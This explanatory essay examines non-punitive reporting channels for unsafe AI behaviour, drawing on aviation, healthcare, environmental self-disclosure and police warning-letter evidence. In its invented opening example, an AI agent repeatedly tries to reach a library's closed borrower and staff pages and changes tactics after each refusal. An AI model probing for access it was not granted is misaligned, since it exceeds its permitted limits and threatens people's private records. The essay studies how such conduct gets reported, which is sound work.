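# Non-punitive channels for third-party reporting of unsafe AI behaviour

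## What is a non-punitive reporting channel, and who takes part in it?

A non-punitive reporting channel is a route for reporting unsafe conduct that normally leads to a warning, a repair or a shared lesson rather than a penalty. Airlines and hospitals have relied on such channels for decades. People who expect punishment for a mistake will hide it if they can, so nobody learns from it.

Researchers now want to apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries and noted that proposals for AI most often use American aviation as their model. They were not sure the model would transfer, because AI developers compete hard and share little, and general-purpose systems can cause harm in any industry.

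Another difficulty is that people who notice an AI system misbehaving are often outsiders reporting somebody else's conduct, whereas the typical reporter in aviation is a pilot who admits straying from his assigned altitude.

### The people and bodies involved

In an invented example, a librarian looks after a town library's website. Anyone may search the catalogue, but borrowers' accounts and the staff pages are closed to the public. In the server's log, which records every request to the site, she finds that a visitor has spent three nights trying to get into the closed pages, changing its approach after each refusal to suit the error message. Search engines do not behave like that, so she concludes that the visitor is an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little supervision. It has not got in. Its requests come from a rented machine at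 a large hosting company, and nothing in them shows who started the agent or why.

If the librarian tells anyone, she becomes a third-party reporter: someone who reports another party's conduct and has no power to punish it. She can block the machine's address, but that blocks only one route, and nobody learns anything from it. The accountable party is the person or organisation that answers for the conduct. Here that is presumably the operator, who runs this particular agent, although some of the fault may lie with the developer that built the AI model inside it.

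A monitor is a person, organisation or program that watches conduct and records what it finds. At the library, it is the logging software. A receiving body takes in reports and decides where they go, while an authority has the legal power to order or to punish. A regulator with a complaints line is both. The hosting company is an intermediary, since it can probably reach an operator whom the librarian cannot. An agent identifier is a label or credential that links an agent to its operator or to someone who can reach the operator. This agent had none, so the librarian had to work out whom to contact.

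What she has seen could count as a flaw, a near miss or an incident, depending on the definitions used. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting form for AI. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. It defines an incident as a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents too. Under the narrower definition of an incident, the three nights at the library were a near miss with respect to the borrowers' records, and the agent's habit of working around refusals looks like a flaw. A strict reader of the library's terms of use could call the attempts themselves a violation, and therefore an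 incident.

The case is still relevant even though the records stayed closed. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of the safety incidents that staff reported had caused no harm, and fewer than 1 percent had caused major harm. A channel that accepted only serious cases would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

Channels also differ in who learns the reporter's name. Only the receiving body knows who made a confidential report, while nobody knows who made an anonymous one. De-identification means removing anything that would show who reported or who was reported. The receiving body cannot call an anonymous reporter back for more details. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American body that collects reports of medication errors, called back more than half of its reporters for details such as a brand name or a photograph of the packaging, according to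 the World Health Organization's 2005 draft guidelines, *Adverse event reporting*.

### Three meanings of "non-punitive"

Calling a reporting channel non-punitive can mean that nobody will punish the reporter, that nobody will punish the party reported, or that the body receiving the report has no power to punish anyone.

In aviation, "non-punitive" usually means that the reporter is protected. According to SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, people who report voluntarily need protection against legal, administrative and disciplinary sanctions, except in cases of gross negligence, wilful violations or crime. The international standard on aviation safety management, as presented by ICAO (2013), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, also requires voluntary reporting systems to be non-punitive and to protect their sources. When pilots report their own mistakes, this protection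 covers the party at fault too, because that is the same person. When an outsider reports, it covers only the reporter. For example, a law against retaliation can fully protect a whistleblower while the company she exposed pays the full fine.

The World Health Organization (WHO) went further in its 2005 guidelines, using "non-punitive" to describe a system in which neither the person who reports nor anyone else involved is punished as a result. Protecting the reported party requires a waiver of sanction, which is a promise not to impose a penalty, although the violation may still go on record. The promise can be conditional. At that time, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, did not mark down a hospital for reporting a grave error so long as the hospital then worked properly to prevent another. Recipients of reports can also waive penalties they have the power to impose,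 as when volunteers clock speeding cars and the police respond with a letter, although they could act more severely.

WHO listed independence separately, meaning that the recipient has no power to punish, and wrote of a "firewall" between the agency that takes reports and the agency that disciplines people. The best-known case is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Wei and Heim think that reporters may trust such a body more because it cannot punish them. But reporters may still be punished if it passes their reports to a body that can. In the Swedish health system of 2005, the national board examined most reports for causes, gave every reporter feedback, and sent a small number of reports to another board that could discipline staff.

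A channel can make all three promises and still require people to report. Denmark's patient safety law of 2004 obliges health workers to report certain events and keeps the reports strictly separate from the system of sanctions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, notes that European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with de-identification and "just culture", the principle that people should be punished for reckless mistakes but not for honest ones. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for the serious incidents that providers of AI systems must report under the European Union's AI Act.

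Proposals for AI tend to combine the promises. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, endorses a legal scholar's advice to separate reporting from liability and to set up independent investigators. A government could adopt either reform without the other. If an independent investigator's findings were used directly in a lawsuit, the investigator would be non-punitive only in the sense of not imposing fines.

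### Reporting yourself and reporting someone else

People who report their own incidents fear mostly for themselves. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, a 2026 survey, covers 232 nurses who had failed to report an accidental exposure to a patient's blood or other body fluids. Of these, 44.8 percent were strongly afraid that others would blame them or think them careless, and 42.2 percent feared for their appraisal, contract or promotion. The remedy they chose most often was an explicit no-blame policy (59.1 percent). The reporting process also deterred some of them. When the nurses had to name a single main reason, slightly more picked a long or complicated process (13.8 percent) than fear of blame (12.5 percent).

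*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 1,891 American doctors, of whom 309 had known in the previous three years of a colleague who was impaired or incompetent. About two thirds of the 309 had reported the most recent case. The 309 also said whether they had held back from reporting at any time in those years, and why. Nineteen percent had believed that someone else was dealing with the problem, 15 percent that nothing would come of a report. Twelve percent had feared retribution, and only 9 percent had thought that the colleague would be punished excessively. These figures are not directly comparable with the nurses' answers, because the nurses rated their fears on a scale and the doctors answered yes or no. A promise to treat the colleague leniently would have addressed the 9 percent's concern, but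 it might well have strengthened the 15 percent's belief that reporting would achieve nothing.

Interviews with nurses help explain such answers. Namadi, Alilu and Habibzadeh (2024) interviewed 22 hospital nurses in Iran for *Nurses' experiences of reporting the medical errors of their colleagues*. One had become known as a "snitch". Another testified in court that a colleague had hit a patient, was given a punishing work schedule, and left the wards for a doctorate. The sample is too small and hand-picked to show how common such experiences are, but the interviews do show that the danger comes largely from the people around the reporter, whom no regulator's waiver binds. Loyalty also discourages reporting. In *Exploration of Nurses' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceived Barriers towards Medication Error Reporting*, a 2018 interview study, one nurse said that she would advise a colleague to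 report her own mistake but would not report it for her.

A waiver therefore removes a penalty that the self-reporter would have brought on herself, but it can influence the third-party reporter only indirectly, because she never faced that penalty. It may ease her conscience about reporting someone else. In *Fitness-to-practice concerns in rural undergraduate medical education*, teachers at a rural medical school said they were reluctant to report colleagues, and one complained that "it's all or nothing, there's no step beyond reporting it to an authority". A channel that normally ends in a warning would supply the missing step. A waiver may also give the accountable party less reason to retaliate or sue.

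A non-punitive response can also burden the people who made the report. One of the nurses in Iran described a colleague who kept mixing antibiotics and giving patients the mixture, whatever the others told him. When they finally reported him in writing, managers didn't punish him. They moved him to a clinic with better working conditions, which left the ward a nurse short.

Other protections, such as anonymity, address an outsider's fears more directly. Wei and Heim think anonymity can be warranted for citizens and other third parties outside the chain of responsibility for an incident, though they also cite evidence that fear of reprisal persists in anonymous systems. The librarian would have different worries, because she doesn't work alongside the operator and her report wouldn't ruin a colleague. An operator with lawyers might conceivably object to her accusation, but she is more likely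 to be deterred by the thought that reporting would be wasted effort. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers who discover flaws in AI systems often don't know where to report them, and that recipients rarely pass reports on to others who need them.

### Goals that conflict

A reporting channel can be used to uncover more unsafe conduct, improve conduct, get redress for the injured, or inform the public, but it is hard for one channel to do all four. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) lists five possible functions of a reporting system: public accountability, response to patients and families, alerts, measuring risk, and learning. It adds that some of these are not always compatible, because staff become less willing to report when they expect the system to hold them to account.

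Secrecy most clearly hinders redress. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected reports from discovery, the procedure by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. But an injured patient may need those reports. Aviation has chosen secrecy, and IFALPA's *Positive Safety Culture*, a paper from the international pilots' federation, describes protections that keep safety data out of disciplinary, civil and criminal proceedings and away from the public.

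Reporting channels do not have to keep everything from the public. In 2005, anyone in Sweden could read the reports sent to the national health board, with patients' personal data withheld, while the equivalent system in England and Wales kept its incident reports closed.

The threat of legal action may also improve conduct. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, who can take them to court. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless firms. For anyone who wants both learning and accountability, Wei and Heim suggest considering separate systems, each with a single goal. But according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), existing reporting frameworks collect different information about the AI systems involved, which reflects a lack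 of agreement about what incident reports are for.

If the agent at the library had got into the borrowers' accounts, the borrowers would want compensation and other libraries would want to know, but the operator might explain what went wrong only if promised that neither would happen. In fact the agent took nothing, and the librarian has a log file and half an hour to spare. It is unclear whether she will report what she saw, whether a warning that carries no penalty would lead the operator to rein the agent in, and how anyone can warn the operator when nobody she can ask knows who it is.

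## Do people report more when reports are not punished?

Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before a new law promised not to punish them, and 980 in the year after. This comparison overstates the promise's effect, because the law changed several other things on the same day. On a fairer comparison, controllers reported about three times as many of the mistakes that had previously got them into trouble.

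### Denmark before and after 2001

Danish pilots reported flight incidents even before the law protected their reports, but the press could obtain those reports and prosecutors could use them, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a government paper for an international conference. In 1997 the civil aviation authority had to disclose the contents of its reports under the freedom of information act. Airlines and other operators criticised the authority, and the accident investigators stopped sending it supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 figure, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. He gave no counts for either year.

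Danish air traffic controllers had reason to fear prosecution as well as press coverage. Prosecutors had taken some of them to court over their mistakes, and the penalties included fines and suspended licences. In 2000 an interviewer on national television asked the head of the controllers' association why Denmark had so many fewer reports than Sweden, which had about as much civil air traffic. She answered that fear of retribution and exposure kept her members from reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. A parliamentary committee asked the association to explain, and in May 2001 parliament unanimously passed a new law. This account comes from incident investigators at Naviair, the company that employs Denmark's controllers, in an appendix to the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL's guidance document *Establishment of ‘Just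 Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006).

From 15 August 2001, pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports had to report certain occurrences and could be fined if they did not. People who reported within 72 hours received immunity from prosecution and discipline. The law exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made it an offence to break their confidentiality. The public got statistics with identifying details removed.

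The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or the abuse of alcohol and drugs. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, investigators may also give a reporter's name to management if they see signs that the reporter is no longer competent. The employer may then order retraining or withdraw a certificate, as long as the purpose is safety and not punishment, so a controller who reports honestly can still lose the right to do the job.

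Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year. Its investigators warned against comparing the 980 directly with the previous year's 15, because the law required controllers to report many kinds of event that they had been free to keep to themselves. Before the law, controllers reported only losses of separation. Reporting these was already compulsory, so the investigators thought they were the best basis for comparison. Reports of losses of separation rose from about 15 a year to 40 to 50, roughly a threefold increase, while total reports rose about 65-fold.

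GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an international network for sharing aviation safety information, places the 40 to 50 losses of separation in the first year, whereas Naviair's own account gives that figure for two years after the law took effect. GAIN also dates the proposal for the law to 2002, when the system had already been running for months, so Naviair's account is probably more reliable. The aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and about 24 percent of them, or some 870, concerned air traffic. This partly supports the figure of 980, since the totals are similar, although they cover overlapping but different periods.

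The increase was smaller for pilots, whose flight safety reports rose by more than 75 percent compared with the old voluntary ones. For them, the law may have done little more than restore the reports lost because of publicity. If the old reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law was introduced, a 75 percent rise would have brought them to only 88 percent of that level. This calculation is rough because the published figures leave a gap between 1998 and 2001 and may not cover exactly the same reports.

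The increase lasted. By late March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, about 3,700 a year, and even in the quietest month it received 205.

### Secrecy, immunity and obligation

The Danish law introduced confidentiality, immunity and a duty to report together, so we cannot tell from the counts how much each contributed. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held briefings to answer their doubts, and let them file reports from any computer with access to the system. It set up a new investigation department, which told reporters what resulted from their reports. A country that copied the law without these measures might see a smaller increase.

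In 1997 the Danish authority lost the power to keep reports secret, and the number of reports fell by half. Judging from the record, the penalties did not change. This suggests that confidentiality matters a good deal even when the threat of punishment stays the same, although publicity could also have made punishment more likely.

The other episode involved a prosecution in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Schiphol in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and abandoned the take-off. Prosecutors later brought a criminal case against three controllers, whom the court found "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish. Controllers' incident reports then fell by 50 percent, according to Moxon in *Flight International*. The head of the Dutch air traffic company said it was still suffering from the effects.

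If the Dutch figure is right, the prospect of a trial can stop people from reporting even when no penalty follows. Those controllers would have needed a promise that nobody would use their reports to prosecute them, which the Danish law offered. A promise not to fine them would have done little to reassure them. The figure is weak evidence, though, because Eurocontrol supplied it while arguing for laws to protect controllers, and Moxon's article gives neither the number of reports nor the period over which they fell.

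A legal duty to report seems less essential. British air traffic controllers work under a mandatory reporting scheme that has run since 1976. Its legal purpose is to prevent accidents, not to attribute blame. NATS, the main British air traffic company, knew of events that the scheme missed because they did not meet the official criteria, and in 2003 it added a voluntary route with similar protections. According to *Keys to Safety Culture* (Werfelman and Paylor, 2007), about a third of all the reports NATS processed were soon arriving that way. Staff were reporting events they had no duty to report, though in a company where protected reporting had existed for decades.

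Even a confidential channel can receive few reports if staff distrust the people who run it. Werfelman and Paylor describe a telephone hotline that the US aviation regulator ran for employees of its air traffic organisation, which had more than 14,600 controllers. The hotline received at most three reports a week. In a 2006 survey, only 9.3 percent of the organisation's employees said they trusted the regulator's management, and the controllers' union said its members feared discipline if they raised safety problems. The low number of reports is consistent with the union's complaint, but it doesn't prove that controllers were hiding hazards, because they could also report in other ways, including to their supervisors.

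The hospital surveys described earlier record what staff say would make them report, but staff may answer sincerely and still not report. Denmark's figures are stronger evidence because they are counts of actual reports before and after a real change in the rules.

### Does disclosure need a threat?

The Danish figures could also support the opposite conclusion. Controllers who kept quiet after August 2001 risked a fine, so perhaps the threat made them report. Research on American companies that break environmental law has explored this possibility. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, a draft by Toffel and Short (2007), summed up earlier studies as showing that companies disclose violations when they fear being caught. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) developed the same idea, that companies police themselves under the threat of enforcement by a regulator.

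They studied the Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1995. A company that finds a violation in its own operations can report it to the EPA within 21 days of finding it, correct it, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent it from happening again. The EPA then reduces or waives the penalty and gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm do not qualify. The company must also report the violation before the EPA would probably have learned of it from its own investigation or a third party.

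A waiver of this kind is attractive only if the company thinks it may otherwise be caught. A company that expects no inspection and no penalty gains little by confessing, and it takes on the cost of repairs and the risk of attracting attention.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* points the other way from *Coerced Confessions*, so the question remains open. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy and whose violations were discovered in the same period. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. Large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones.

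The choice of comparison group may partly explain that result. Every company in it had violated the law and been caught, presumably in many cases by an inspector, so the group would tend to have had many inspections. If inspections also prompted the other 551 companies to disclose, both groups could have had similar numbers of inspections, and the comparison would not show the effect. A direct measure of the threat's effect would also need to include companies that broke the law without being caught, but no database contains them.

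There is less dispute about what the companies disclosed. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big field, small potatoes* compared violations disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA detected through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor. Over 90 percent concerned reporting and record-keeping, and they were less likely to involve emissions. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* likewise found that companies tended to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting requirements rather than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits. Pfaff and Sanchirico wondered whether some companies were disclosing small violations to distract inspectors from large ones. A lenient channel may therefore bring in many reports but not the most important ones.

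Minor disclosures can still be useful if they show that a company is really checking itself. Toffel and Short (2008) tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, using data on facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act. They combined disclosure records with records of inspections and violations from 1991 to 2003 and figures on accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

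On average, the facilities that disclosed violations went on to have fewer accidental releases, and regulators inspected them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these effects only among facilities with clean records. They explained that disclosure helps regulators tell companies apart, because confessing a violation is risky, and a company with much to hide has more reason to avoid that risk than one whose other operations would survive an inspection. In the version published three years later, Toffel and Short (2011) reported that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

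Regulators interpreted disclosure differently. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed, but another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others. A former EPA lawyer recalled that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag". A company that suspects its inspector thinks this way has a reason not to disclose even when fines are waived.

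Later work by Short and Toffel, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, found that companies keep their promises to police themselves more because regulators are watching than because regulators threaten them. The finding concerns what companies do after making such promises, so it can't show what makes them disclose in the first place. It does suggest that a channel could greatly reduce its penalties and still be effective, provided its users believe that someone would notice if they stayed silent.

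The aviation evidence is compatible with this. A loss of separation leaves traces in radar and voice recordings, and at least one other person, the pilot, may have seen it, so a Danish controller who said nothing had some reason to expect discovery. Immunity made reporting safe, while the fine and the other witness made silence risky. The effect of immunity cannot be separated from the effect of that risk in the Danish counts.

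### Why more reports can mean fewer accidents, or more

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share of them that people report. If Danish controllers had 60 losses of separation a year both before and after the law, the rise from 15 reports to 45 would mean that they had gone from reporting a quarter of them to reporting three quarters. If they had always reported every one, the same rise would mean that losses of separation had tripled. The counts alone fit both explanations, but the television interview and the comparison with Sweden make an increase in reporting far more believable.

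Naviair's investigators expected outsiders to take a rise in reports as a sign that flying had become less safe. They warned managers that a system like theirs would bring unwelcome news, and that the safest companies would at first look like the unsafe ones. When the authority published its first figures, most of the media were much more interested in how unsafe Danish aviation seemed than in the reporting system. Switzerland has had a milder version of this problem. FOCA's *Separation minima*, a page from the Swiss aviation office, attributes a rise in recorded losses of separation in 2024 to a growing number of reports from controllers at Zurich.

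One way around this is to compare minor reports with events that are hard to hide. At NATS, reports rose from just over 1,600 in 2005 to 1,700 in 2006, a 10 percent increase relative to the number of aircraft handled, while the number of serious incidents stayed largely unchanged. If flying had become more dangerous, serious incidents would probably have risen too. But one year is a short period, and the steady number of serious incidents also means that the extra reports had not yet measurably improved safety.

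A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In autumn 2002 the Danish authority ran a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Christensen's figures for private flying show 23 incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, and then a steady decline to 9 in 2006. The jump after the campaign may mean only that pilots had learned what to report. Christensen took the later decline for a real improvement. He may be right, since the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, so pilots had evidently not tired of reporting altogether, but they could still have tired of reporting incursions.

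The environmental studies are partly open to the same objection. Toffel and Short sensibly judged companies by their toxic releases rather than by the number of violations they disclosed, but companies file the release figures themselves, so a facility that had become careless about its paperwork would look cleaner than it was.

### What carries over to outsiders

Nearly everyone in these studies reported themselves or their own company, and immunity spared them a penalty that outsiders never face. The threefold rise in reporting among Danish controllers is therefore a poor guide to how many more outsiders would report if the accountable party received a warning instead of a fine.

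American air traffic controllers have regularly told an independent body about other people's conduct, even though few employees in their organisation trusted management. Between September 2006 and February 2007, controllers filed 1,278 of the 20,805 reports that reached NASA's confidential system, or about 50 a week. According to an official quoted by Werfelman and Paylor, most of the controllers' reports concerned unsafe conditions that arose from something pilots had done. Nobody measured how many reports controllers would have filed if the pilots had faced harsher or milder consequences. Controllers are also trained to spot a pilot's mistake and know where to report it, unlike most people who encounter a misbehaving AI agent.

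The effect of secrecy should carry over to outsiders better than the effect of immunity. Danish reports halved after the authority had to reveal them, and an outsider can fear exposure as much as a pilot can, particularly if the accountable party might retaliate or sue. Feedback may matter too, since many doctors had kept quiet about a colleague because they expected nothing to come of a report. Naviair answered every reporter twice, on receiving the report and when the analysis was complete.

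The Danish law also covers one person reporting another. Pilots and controllers often see the same event from two sides, and each has to report it. If a pilot reports a situation that a controller created, the report does not incriminate the controller, as long as the controller reports it too. The pilot can report it without feeling that this will ruin someone, because the controller can still claim immunity. The controller has to assume that the pilot will report, and has 72 hours from the event to do the same.

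The EPA's rule is stricter, since a company can lose its waiver if a third party's information would have exposed the violation first. But it gives outsiders a similar influence, because the more likely they are to report, the sooner a company has to confess to get lenient treatment. Short described activists who monitor companies as "another source of surveillance".

Under both rules, an outsider's report can give the accountable party a reason to come forward, even if the outsider gains nothing from the waiver. This works only if the accountable party knows that someone may have been watching and believes that the authority could trace the conduct to it. The authority can identify a controller from the duty roster and a factory from its address. But the agent at the library left only the address of a rented machine, and the agent's operator may not know that it tried the closed pages.

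## Does a warning change the behaviour of the party warned?

Warnings seem to work best when people have broken a rule by oversight and the authorities can check whether they have corrected it. In Britain, most uninsured vehicles become insured after the police write to their keepers, and a comparison with keepers who got no letter suggests that the letters caused much of this change. The evidence that warnings reduce speeding is much weaker. A driver who slows down after a warning can start speeding again the next day, usually without anyone noticing.

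### From the roadside to the letterbox

Speeding letters are an everyday example of a warning that starts with an outsider's report. In Community Speedwatch, a national scheme, residents measure the speed of passing cars and report the fast ones to the police. They cannot stop or fine anyone. The College of Policing's *Community Speedwatch scheme* (2024) describes how the scheme works in Thames Valley, a police area west of London.

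The volunteers work in groups of at least three, or two if they have a speed detector on a tripod, at spots that a police constable has approved. They note each speeding car's speed, number plate, make and model, and upload the records when they finish. An online platform checks the number plates against Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency records and passes the data to the police overnight. Police volunteers vetted by the force then look up the registered keeper, the person officially responsible for the vehicle, and fill in and post a standard letter. One constable coordinates the scheme, which had 270 groups and 1,841 volunteers by October 2023.

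Nothing further happens to most keepers, but officers go to the keeper's address as soon as they can if the vehicle was travelling at "over 100% of the speed limit". The phrase presumably means more than twice the limit, because every speeding vehicle exceeds 100% of it.

Devon & Cornwall Police, in south-west England, has more detailed rules, which appear in its *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2026). The force posts the letter within 15 days of the volunteers' session, wherever in the country the keeper lives. A keeper gets at most three letters in any 12 months, and the rules provide for a final warning. After three recordings in 12 months, the force will typically consider sending officers to speak to the keeper. Officers may go sooner if the speed would have meant an immediate court summons had the police measured it, if there were other traffic offences, or if police data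 indicate a high risk.

The vehicle's keeper, who receives the letter, may not have been driving. In the letter, the police ask "the drivers" to keep to the speed limit, but the keeper may be a parent whose son had borrowed the car or a company with a dozen vans. In *Enveloping the research evidence*, a review of research on police warning letters, Savigar-Shaw and Wells argue that such keepers should have to pass the letter on to the driver. An employer who does so may well have more influence over the driver than the police do. If the keeper throws the letter away, the driver isn't warned and the police will not know.

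To issue a fine, the police would have to establish who was driving. Savigar-Shaw and Wells note that warnings require less proof than other responses because they usually bring no official record or consequences. Warnings therefore suit reports from outsiders, whose evidence often justifies a letter but not a prosecution.

### Why few second letters prove little

By October 2023 the Thames Valley volunteers had reported 49,285 vehicles, and 94.51 percent of the drivers had received no second letter. The force knows only that no volunteer recorded these drivers again, but it describes them as having "not offended".

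The Thames Valley figure of 94.51 percent, the share of warned drivers who did not get a second letter, does not show whether the letters reduced speeding. A driver gets a second letter only if he speeds again and volunteers are there to record it. Suppose that the police write to 1,000 speeding drivers, all of them ignore the letter, and each has a 5.5 percent chance of being recorded speeding again. About 55 will get a second letter and 945 will not, which is almost exactly the Thames Valley result. The numbers would be the same if half the drivers gave up speeding for good and each of the others had an 11 percent chance of being recorded again.

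The chance of a second recording was probably low. By November 2022, 13 months after the scheme launched across the area, volunteers had spent 8,298 hours at the roadside and had 962 approved sites. That is an average of less than nine hours per site, and less still if the force counted each volunteer's hours separately. Someone who sped past the same site every day would seldom have met a volunteer with a speed gun. Some groups go out far more than others and many drivers pass several sites, so the chance would have been higher for some drivers, but a low rate of second letters is still unsurprising.

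Some drivers would also have stopped appearing in the records without a letter. Some rarely speed and happened to be recorded on a day when they did. Others sold the car or were only passing through.

The police could measure the letters' effect by withholding the first letter from a random group of speeding drivers and comparing the share of drivers in each group whom volunteers record speeding again. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *A reminder encouraged SSI recipients to self-report changes in earnings earlier* (2020) describes a similar American test involving Supplemental Security Income, a welfare benefit whose recipients have to report changes in their earnings. In that experiment, 40,000 randomly chosen recipients received a reminder letter and 10,000 did not. Three months later, those with a letter were 34 percent more likely to have reported earnings. The recipients were not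 known to have done anything wrong, so the result does not carry over to speeding drivers, but it shows that a large random comparison is practical.

Nobody seems to have done this for Speedwatch. The College of Policing classes the Thames Valley scheme as "evaluated locally" and says its collection of research on reducing crime contains no best-available evidence on using volunteers to reduce speeding. Savigar-Shaw and Wells see early signs that the approach can influence drivers, but also find a lack of formal evaluation.

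The threat of a police visit may not add much. If a third recording were as unlikely as a second, only about 3 in 1,000 speeders who hadn't changed their behaviour would reach the three recordings that typically prompt a visit in Devon and Cornwall. This estimate applies another force's figures to Devon and Cornwall's rules, so it is rough at best. Drivers may also overestimate the risk of a visit, particularly after a letter has shown them somebody is watching.

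### Letters to uninsured keepers

The evidence for Operation Tutelage is much better. In this programme, police cameras read passing vehicles' number plates, and a computer looks them up in the insurers' national database. If a vehicle appears to have no insurance, its keeper gets an advisory letter in the name of the local police force. Vehicles that stay uninsured go on a list for officers to stop.

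The Motor Insurers' Bureau's *How does Operation Tutelage work?* (2024) reports that 704,554 letters had been sent by December 2023 and that 546,139 vehicles were insured afterwards, or 78 percent of the number of letters. Keele University's *Keele research behind major boost in number of insured UK drivers* reports that by 2026 the number of letters had passed one million and the share was still 78 percent. The Bureau's presentation also gives figures of 57 percent for keepers who act on the letter and 43 percent for those who do not respond. It doesn't explain the difference between the 78 and 57 percent figures, which may cover different periods or count different things.

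Some keepers would have renewed their insurance without a letter, so these percentages alone are open to the same doubt as the Speedwatch figure. But Tutelage also has a comparison group. The National Road Safety Conference's *Operation Tutelage* reports that in an independent evaluation in 2020, people who received a letter were 4.4 times more likely to reinsure their vehicle than people who did not.

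If 4.4 is the ratio between the two groups' shares, and 78 percent of those who received a letter took out insurance, then about 18 percent would have done so without one. The letters would account for the other 60 percentage points. If the share with a letter was 57 percent instead, the same calculation gives about 13 percent without one and an effect of 44 points. Both estimates are rough because the ratio is from 2020 and the percentages are from other years, but even the smaller effect is large.

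The result might look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the Conference's summary does not state whether the letter recipients were chosen at random, so part of the gap could come from differences that already existed between the two groups. Second, the people who describe the programme's success have a stake in it. The Bureau funds the programme, and Helen Wells of Keele University, who co-wrote the review of warning letters, designed the letter.

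Still, there is good reason to expect a letter about insurance to work better than one about speed. Police officers told the evaluators that most cases came from an administrative error or an oversight by the keeper. The letter tells these people something they didn't know and can act on. One parent wrote to thank the police, saying a daughter had avoided penalty points and the loss of her car. A speeding driver, by contrast, may have missed a sign but has usually chosen to ignore the speedometer.

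Insurance is also easy to check. The programme uses about 15,400 cameras, which read 78 million number plates a day, so a keeper who does nothing will probably come to the attention of the police again. This is far more monitoring than a few hours at the roadside each year.

The letters may also help the police choose whom to stop. Of the vehicles police stopped and seized because of a Tutelage marker, 62.7 percent were involved in other offences. People who ignore a polite letter about insurance seem likely to break other rules too. The Bureau gives no matching figure for uninsured vehicles whose keepers had no letter, so it is hard to say how much the warning improved the selection.

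### Trials of letters to drivers

Older trials of letters to drivers, summarised by Savigar-Shaw and Wells, produced mixed results. Epperson and Harano found in 1975 that drivers who had received warning letters later had fewer collisions but not fewer convictions. Anderson found in 1978 that traffic safety material had no benefit, regardless of its topic or how closely it matched the driver. Jones reported in 1997 that the effect of letters on later accidents and violations depended on the driver's age and the letter's tone.

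The most informative recent trial covered 16,155 drivers caught by speed cameras in Queensland, Australia, in 2017. All received the usual fine. About half, in batches chosen at random, also received a letter that gave the number of people killed and injured in speed-related crashes and explained how the state sets speed limits and spends the money from fines. Over the next 12 months, drivers aged 25 and over who had received the letter were 11 percent less likely to get another speeding fine than those who had received only the fine. Younger drivers showed no difference, and the letter did not reduce other kinds of traffic offences in either age group.

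This trial, known as the Queensland Speeding Engagement Trial, avoids the main weakness of the Speedwatch figures, since drivers in both groups should have had much the same chance of passing a camera again. But the letter came on top of a fine, so the trial shows that a well-written explanation can make a penalty work somewhat better, but not whether an explanation would work without a penalty.

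The results differ sharply from those in Tutelage. One letter roughly quadrupled the share of people who complied, while the other cut repeat fines by about a ninth, and only among older drivers. The outcomes are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that a warning is less effective when people already know the rule and must decide on every journey whether to follow it.

The sender may matter too. Linos and colleagues found in 2024 that people are more likely to act on letters that look formal, because they take formality as a sign that the message is credible and important. Savigar-Shaw and Wells conclude that a speeding letter should carry the police logo and a senior officer's signature, not the name of the volunteer group. Some drivers distrust the volunteers, and may well take a resident's complaint more seriously if it comes on police letterhead.

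### How warnings protect scarce penalties

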